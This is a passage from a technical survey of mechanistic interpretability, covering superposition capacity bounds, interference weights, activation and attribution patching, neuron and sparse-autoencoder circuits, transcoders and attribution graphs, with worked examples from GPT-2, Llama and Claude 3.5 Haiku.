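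Hänni and colleagues prove that about $m^{2/3}$ neurons suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features are themselves in superposition. With added layers that clean up errors, a deep network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. The proofs assume that features are either on or off and that very few are on at once, and they describe how network size grows when the number of features is very large. The ignored factors can be enormous. In the simplest version, where each input feature has its own line, the proof uses on the order of $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons for a maximum error of $\varepsilon$. With natural logarithms, a hidden constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, this gives about 518 million neurons for 1,000 features, about a thousand times as many as a network with one neuron for each pair of features.

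Adler and Shavit prove that a network with $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Their proof counts the different sets of weights a layer would need. Suppose a layer must be able to match $m$ input features one-to-one with $m$ output features in any arrangement, with its weights determining which. There are $m!$ possible arrangements and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 m!$ bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix needs at least 1,520 neurons, however the network is designed.

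The bound covers this rerouting task and pairwise ANDs, and it holds even if the network makes some errors. It assumes a fixed number of bits per weight and a single architecture that must handle every task in the class. Adler and Shavit give a design that nearly reaches the limit, computing $m$ outputs without errors using about $\sqrt{m}\,\log m$ neurons, if only a constant number of inputs are active. Storage capacity can therefore grow exponentially with a network's width, while the capacity to compute grows roughly with the square of the width. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* reaches the same conclusion by packing many small circuits into one wide network, which only works if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons.

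It is less clear that training produces such designs. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found one of their techniques, which routes inputs to separate overlapping channels, in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Another apparent example was a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of universal AND, so trained networks may not resemble the tidy constructions.

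### Connections that nobody should read

A researcher who had a perfect list of a model's features could multiply the model's matrices together to get the direct effect of each feature on every other. Each of these effects is called a virtual weight. If the features are in superposition, many of the virtual weights are by-products of the overlap between features, known as interference weights.

The triangle network is meant to copy each feature to its own output, so the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the actual matrix $W^T W$, all six off-diagonal entries are −0.5. Anyone who read these entries as a circuit would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two, although the task contains no such relationship.

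Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpreted the 2022 toy model in this way. They trained two copies from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, whereas the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In that model, keeping only the large weights would mostly pick out the useful ones. In a harder version, which squeezed a random circuit over 128 features into 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights were similar in size. Olah and colleagues presented all of this as an informal note with low confidence.

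They also offered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, but nobody knows the ideal weights of a real model. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) applied the second definition to a trained transformer with one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using 4,096 learned features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. This gave a total of 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

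One of the model's tasks was to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight worsens every prediction it affects. It exists because the direct path has about 16.8 million token-to-token weights that all pass through 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently. The path bypasses the transcoder and connects ordinary tokens, so a poor choice of learned features cannot explain the result.

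Turner and colleagues scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how far it moves the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The "utions" weight was large but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweighed it. Size was a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and were very helpful.

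Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (natural-log units of prediction error), against a total of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the middle range contained both helpful and harmful weights, which could not be distinguished by effectiveness.

What remained was still large. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had a positive average helpfulness. About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would make the model sparser. That idea motivates the methods that decompose the weights themselves, but this experiment does not test it.

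### Is there superposition in the neurons?

The "IN" to "utions" weight goes through the residual stream and bypasses the MLP. It is good evidence of superposition in the stream and no evidence of superposition among neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this is where the line falls. She believes that a typical transformer, well trained and with no capacity to spare, uses something like superposition to compress the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

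- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
- VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The second reason is hard to dispute, since a deep model has far more neurons than stream dimensions. But this shows only that neurons need less compression than the stream. The MLP in Turner and colleagues' model has 1,024 neurons, four times the number of stream dimensions (256), but that would still be far fewer neurons than features if a layer had to handle millions of features.

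The first and third reasons either both hold or both fail. Adler and Shavit's design removes errors completely, so interference does not rule out computing in superposition in theory. Whether the benefits of this correction outweigh its drawbacks in a trained model is an empirical question, and the evidence from toy models is mixed. VPD's count may be too low, because the method may merge several computations into one part or miss rare ones. Having fewer parts than neurons also does not mean that each part sits in its own neuron.

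Language models also recall more facts than they have neurons, but this is less of a problem for Linsefors than it seems, because a fact does not need its own neuron. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write facts directly into an MLP's weights without training, and the number of parameters needed for $F$ facts grows as $F \log F$. On this account, capacity depends on the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of neurons.

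Neurons can also represent something jointly without superposition. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread divides distributed representations into superposition and composition. In composition, a few properties combine in different ways to represent many things. For example, if one neuron promotes capital cities and another promotes anything French, together they favour "Paris", though neither neuron represents unrelated properties.

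### What follows for circuits

A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis, which is impossible for the triangle. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas for this reason. In 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap) disputed how much of a problem polysemantic neurons are.

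When neurons do represent features in superposition, counting neurons is a misleading way to measure a circuit's size. In the universal AND example, 50 neurons detect the pair (1, 2). Zeroing one of them lowers the average from 1 to 0.98 and slightly disturbs every other pair that neuron helps detect. Keeping only 25 of the 50 preserves half the signal. This is distributed computation by the tests of faithfulness and completeness, but in terms of features it is a circuit with two inputs and one output.

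Researchers who train sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries hope to recover descriptions of the second kind. Superposition is a reason to look beyond single neurons, but it does not guarantee that the circuits they find will be small, because a behaviour could still depend on three features or on thousands.

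## Circuits of heads and neurons found for chosen tasks

Researchers have to measure whether a behaviour depends on three parts or three thousand, and their main tool is activation patching. They take two prompts that differ in one word and copy activations from one run of the model into the other. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The procedure has four steps:

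1. Run the model on the plural prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the singular prompt and record the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run the singular prompt again, but replace one component's activation at one token with the stored plural value, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference, restore the original activation and move on to the next component.

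Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the singular prompt and −3 on the plural one. If patching one head moves the difference from 3 to 0, half of the way to −3, Yao and colleagues would give that head a sufficiency of (3 − 0) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5.

Patching also shows where information is at each layer. In the earliest layers the two runs differ only at the subject, so patching at "key" changes the verb and patching at "cabinet" has no effect. In late layers the effects are reversed. Attention heads in between move the subject's number to the end of the phrase, and patching them one at a time shows which ones do so.

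### The indirect object circuit

The founding example is the name task in GPT-2 small, known as indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads matter and which later components use their output. Ordinary patching cannot identify those components, because a patched activation affects everything downstream. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes what one chosen receiver gets from a head without letting the change travel through other heads.

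Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and first found the three Name Mover heads, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they looked for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, and found four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John). Another round of path patching led to the heads that supply those four. Put in the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

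- At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before, and where. Induction Heads do the same job by a longer route, using Previous Token Heads that have marked "went" as the word after "John".
- At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads collect this record from the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from both Johns.
- The Name Movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

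The record works mainly by indicating a position, since the position of the first "John" had more effect on the Name Movers than the name itself did.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Besides the five classes above, it includes the two heads that work against the right name and eight backups for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, but 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, take part somewhere in the sentence. The circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance but, as noted earlier, is incomplete.

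The 26-head circuit also leaves out half the model, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and kept every MLP running. When they removed the MLPs one at a time, only removing the first did much harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. So the later MLPs together do something essential, though no single one of them is needed for it, and the circuit doesn't show what that is.

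Wang and colleagues did use the explanation to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

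### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments systematically. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. ACDC works backwards from the output, and at each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original ones, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the name circuit.

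ACDC cuts edges one at a time, so it misses backups. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC cuts the first one it tests because the behaviour doesn't change, then keeps the second because the behaviour now depends on it. The search order determines which edge ends up in the circuit.

Cost is the other problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so patching each neuron separately would take 458,752 runs for every token of every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, using the gradient of the output measure $m$ with respect to each activation $a$:

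$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to the edges between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Averaged over their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods.

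The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, which it often does not. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The neuron's output rises by 2, but the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients, a popular fix, averages the gradient at several points on the path from the original value to the patched one. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, seven have a gradient of 1, and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This takes ten backward passes, and in deep networks the gradients along the path can be noisy.

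Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model in which every nonlinear step is frozen at its value for the current prompt. For instance, RelP treats the sigmoid inside Swish, the attention weights and the normalisation factors as constants. Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. With $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the true output of 9. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the scores in each layer still add up to the total.

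On the name task, *RelP* (2025) found that these scores matched full activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The advantage is smaller for large components. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on whole heads and MLP layers. RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching, compared with 0.74 for random choice. In a competition built on the same benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

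### Why neuron circuits became small

Arora and colleagues showed that much of the belief that neuron circuits are too large to be useful came from where and how people had measured them. Most researchers had held this belief for years, and it was one reason to build circuits from learned features instead. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence templates, using 300 pairs of prompts per template to find the circuit and 40 to test it. They ranked components by attribution score, kept the top $k$, replaced the activations of the rest with their averages, and recorded faithfulness and completeness as $k$ grew.

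They first switched from measuring MLP outputs, as earlier comparisons had done, to measuring MLP activations. An MLP layer's output is the sum of what all its neurons write to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B this sum has 4,096 coordinates, and each neuron usually writes to all of them. If a circuit depends on one neuron, it can include either that neuron's single activation or thousands of output coordinates. Circuits over activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits over outputs. Earlier studies that reported large "neuron" circuits had counted output coordinates, which have no special status.

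Even then, neurons did somewhat worse than learned features when Arora and colleagues ranked them with integrated gradients. Switching to RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A ranking method can change the apparent size of a circuit because the circuit consists of the top-ranked neurons. If poor estimates rank a useful neuron 5,000th, the circuit needs 5,000 neurons to include it. RelP's simplifications cannot have inflated the result, since Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons in the original model. Using activations instead of outputs also gave much smaller circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when the search used single prompts without a matching counterpart.

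Some of the neurons have an obvious connection to grammar. In several languages, one in layer 17 fires on plural nouns and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "be". Neurons at the subject tend to be in the middle layers and track the noun's number, while those at the last word before the verb are mostly in late layers.

The count of 200 neurons out of 458,752 covers only part of the computation, because the test ablated neurons and left attention running, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues did. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

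Yao and colleagues got further in a smaller model, Pythia-1B. They found 18 neurons and a single attention head that carry most of the agreement signal, and this circuit also worked on other sentence types and on sentences from Wikipedia. But their threshold was more lenient. When they counted neurons at the subject throughout training, they took the smallest group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

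The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, with 99% accuracy, and its accuracy changed little afterwards, but its mechanism kept changing. At first a diffuse collection of neurons produced the agreement, and later a much smaller group did. Two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training, and a third later replaced them. Many of the same neurons remained important but came to work through the new head. A circuit found in one checkpoint may therefore be out of date in the next, even if the outputs look the same.

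### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement requires carrying one piece of information from the subject to the verb. A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 50 such questions in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any group except "state" changed the top answer in the way the group's label suggested.

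Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the questions in the set. This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step, and that part of the second step depends on a single neuron.

The result is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism. Arora and colleagues selected them because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 neurons also had high scores. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, reasoning that these carry no information about the task. And they chose how strongly to steer each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation, which can push a model well outside its usual range. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates how neurons are grouped and described, and applies this to the same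 capitals task and to harmful medical advice.

### Twenty-eight neurons, or three thousand

Researchers have found both a very small neuron circuit and a much larger one for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle on which it represents the months.

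Feucht and colleagues established this with a finer version of patching. They trained a small matrix to find a subspace of the residual stream, at most 16 dimensions, in which swapping values between two prompts changes only one quantity. Swapping the starting month this way succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the layer 18 MLP, but success fell by about 80 percentage points just after it, because the MLP had begun to combine the month with the number of months to add.

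They then patched the sum from one task into another. Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Moving the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

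Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, have output vectors that lie mostly in the subspace that holds the sum. They include all 16 neurons for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero cut it only to 86%, and most of the new errors came when both numbers were large.

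The 28 neurons divide into clusters, each of which tracks the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the period-2 cluster registers an even number and the period-5 cluster registers a remainder of 4, which together leave 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on. Period 20 narrows this to 14, 34, 54, 74 and 94, and period 100 leaves only 14. Within a cluster, several neurons each add a vector, and the total points at the correct angle, much as in the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two period-2 neurons, the model's probability shifted to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The 28 neurons are therefore a small part of the network that several tasks reuse, and no single neuron encodes the answer. Deleting them to stop the model adding numbers would also damage its answers about dates and times.

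Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier found a messier circuit in a closely related model, Llama 3 8B. They patched prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found that only a few heads mattered but most MLP layers did. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but this is less impressive because it kept most of the MLPs whole. Within the layers, they needed about 200 neurons in each of the last 16, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for an operation were unique to it.

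Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons to rules like these, and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm for arithmetic. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on prompts that did not fit it. Other rules still apply to the same prompt, so the model does not depend entirely on any one rule.

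The counts of 28 and 3,200 neurons can't be compared directly, because Feucht and colleagues restricted a single layer and left the other 31 intact, while Nikankin and colleagues restricted 16 layers at once. The second group also used numbers up to 1,000, against 100 for the first. The difference between a "heuristic" and an "algorithm" may also be partly one of description. A neuron that fires when a number is even follows a simple rule, and it also has a period of 2. Feucht and colleagues add evidence that some such neurons fit together into a general method, which works on months as well as on numbers.

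### What chosen tasks leave out

People picked all of these tasks partly because they are easy to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for using the name task: the right answer is a single token, success is easy to score, and the template varies in controlled ways. A model may well be able to handle a task with these properties using few parts. Explaining a legal argument or deceiving a user takes many tokens, and no one-word change turns either into its opposite.

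The scoring also makes circuits look smaller. A logit difference between "is" and "are" depends only on those two words, so a circuit could get a perfect score even if it rated an unrelated word above both. Mean ablation has a similar effect because every prompt calls for a verb. The averages retain that information, so the circuit can leave out the neurons that compute it. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones that choose between a singular and a plural verb, given that a verb is due.

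Many studies also discard the prompts that a model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues did so when finding their circuit. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) did the same when comparing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. On the name task, both models in a pair were right about 85% of the time, so few prompts were discarded. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, both were right only about 20% of the time. Such an analysis therefore describes a smaller share of a model's behaviour on harder tasks. Kong and colleagues do not treat their 1,000 top-scoring connections as a complete circuit.

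Researchers can also let a search propose the tasks instead of choosing them by hand. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, drawn mostly from web text, Wikipedia and mathematics. For each prompt they recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. This gave thousands of groups, which they tested by ablation on another ten million prompts.

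One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the six were kept, along with four neurons that are active on nearly every input, removing the other 86,006 neurons in the same six layers gave a median of only 0.053. This is strong evidence of recurrence, since the same few neurons produce the behaviour across thousands of unrelated sentences. The six also compensate for one another's removal. On a sample of prompts, removing any one of them had almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed them all.

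Groups like this are not typical of the model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that was necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. When a group had to account for at least 12 layers, the share fell from 10.3% to 3.3%. Most groups involved common phrases or the suppression of particular words, and only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation. The true share of behaviours with small circuits could be higher, because the search can miss groups and covers only the last token of each prompt. It also excluded the final two layers, where even single predictions seemed to depend on more neurons.

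## Circuits built from learned features

Polysemantic neurons make even a small circuit hard to read, so many researchers instead look for circuits among the features learned by a second network. These features are usually easier to interpret, but the circuits belong partly to the second network, and researchers need further experiments to find out whether the original model works the same way.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

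A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in a model, such as the output of an MLP layer. It turns the vector into a list of feature activations $f$, then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so apart from a constant, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The list is much longer than the vector. Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every dimension of Pythia-70M. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

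$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large amount of text.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which would not be enough on its own. An SAE with this many features could assign two to every coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, and copy the vector perfectly without finding any meaningful features. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which encourages the SAE to describe each vector with only a few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

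This loss includes no term for meaning, so researchers have to test whether people can understand the features. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The reconstruction errors amounted to 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues added these errors to their circuits as separate nodes, so the features and errors together reproduced the original activations exactly.

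### Agreement in fewer than 100 nodes

To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, averaged the effects over many sentences, and kept the nodes above a threshold. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour on held-out sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit destroyed the behaviour, while doing the same with neurons meant ablating hundreds. The researchers tested the circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components mostly handle specific words and might not carry over to new sentences.

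The comparison with neurons favours features less than it appears to. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, and Arora and colleagues later found circuits of true MLP neurons that were as small as feature circuits. An error node also counts as one node even though it contains a vector of unexplained activity. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance dropped severely, but it dropped less when they removed those for the MLPs and attention layers.

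A stricter threshold produced a circuit small enough to label by hand, but it explained much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. It contained two sensible pathways. In one, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry the number to the end of it.

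### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAE features describe activity at one place in the model, but a circuit also includes the connections between places. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. To see how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through all those neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. A gradient gives a quick estimate, but only for the current prompt.

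A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and has to reproduce the MLP's output, so its reconstruction loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. It can therefore take the MLP's place. Ignoring attention and the rescaling of the stream, the effect of feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer is then

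$$\underbrace{a_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{d_i \cdot e_j}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$. If $a_i$ is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 2 to the input of feature $j$. The fixed part comes directly from the weights and is the same for every prompt.

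Transcoder features were no harder to interpret than SAE features in a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M. Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

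$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with a separate decoder matrix for each pair of layers. This helps because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The merging also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler picture is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

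### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features led to one output on one prompt, and how they affected each other. One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". They build the graph as follows:

1. Replace every MLP layer with the cross-layer transcoder's features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. Hold these fixed.
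3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. Each node supplies the missing amount as a constant, so the substitute's output now matches the model's exactly.
4. Compute the edges. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and one backward pass finds all the contributions to a given node.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
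6. Group related features, predict what should happen if a group is suppressed or boosted, and test the prediction in the original model.

In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in its position in the acronym. These letter features then promote a "say DAG" feature.

Pruning has to take indirect influence into account. Suppose the "Austin" output receives 3 units of input from a "Texas" feature and 1 directly from the token "Dallas", while "Texas" receives 2 from "Dallas" and 2 from an error node. In proportions, "Austin" gets 0.75 of its input from "Texas" and 0.25 from "Dallas", and "Texas" gets half from each of its sources. The total influence of "Dallas" is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the error node accounts for the other 0.375. For a whole graph, with these proportions in a matrix $A$,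 the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features before pruning, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

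Researchers then combine related features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features for "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no single method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another automatic method.

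### Recall, rhyme and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder had 30 million features.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". To test this step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route operated alongside a shortcut.

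Their second case was a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second line the model ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the final word and the wording that led up to it. Steering these features at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model had not planned.

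For 36 + 59, the graph showed parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The model needs intermediate features like this one because a single feature cannot detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Its input would be one term for the first number plus another for the second, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires for the first two, which both sum to 5, must therefore also fire for at least one of the other two, which sum to 4 and 6.

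Reversing the activation of the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths could be disrupted separately, which is evidence that they were real, although the graph did not predict every result. The parallel rules resemble those that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons.

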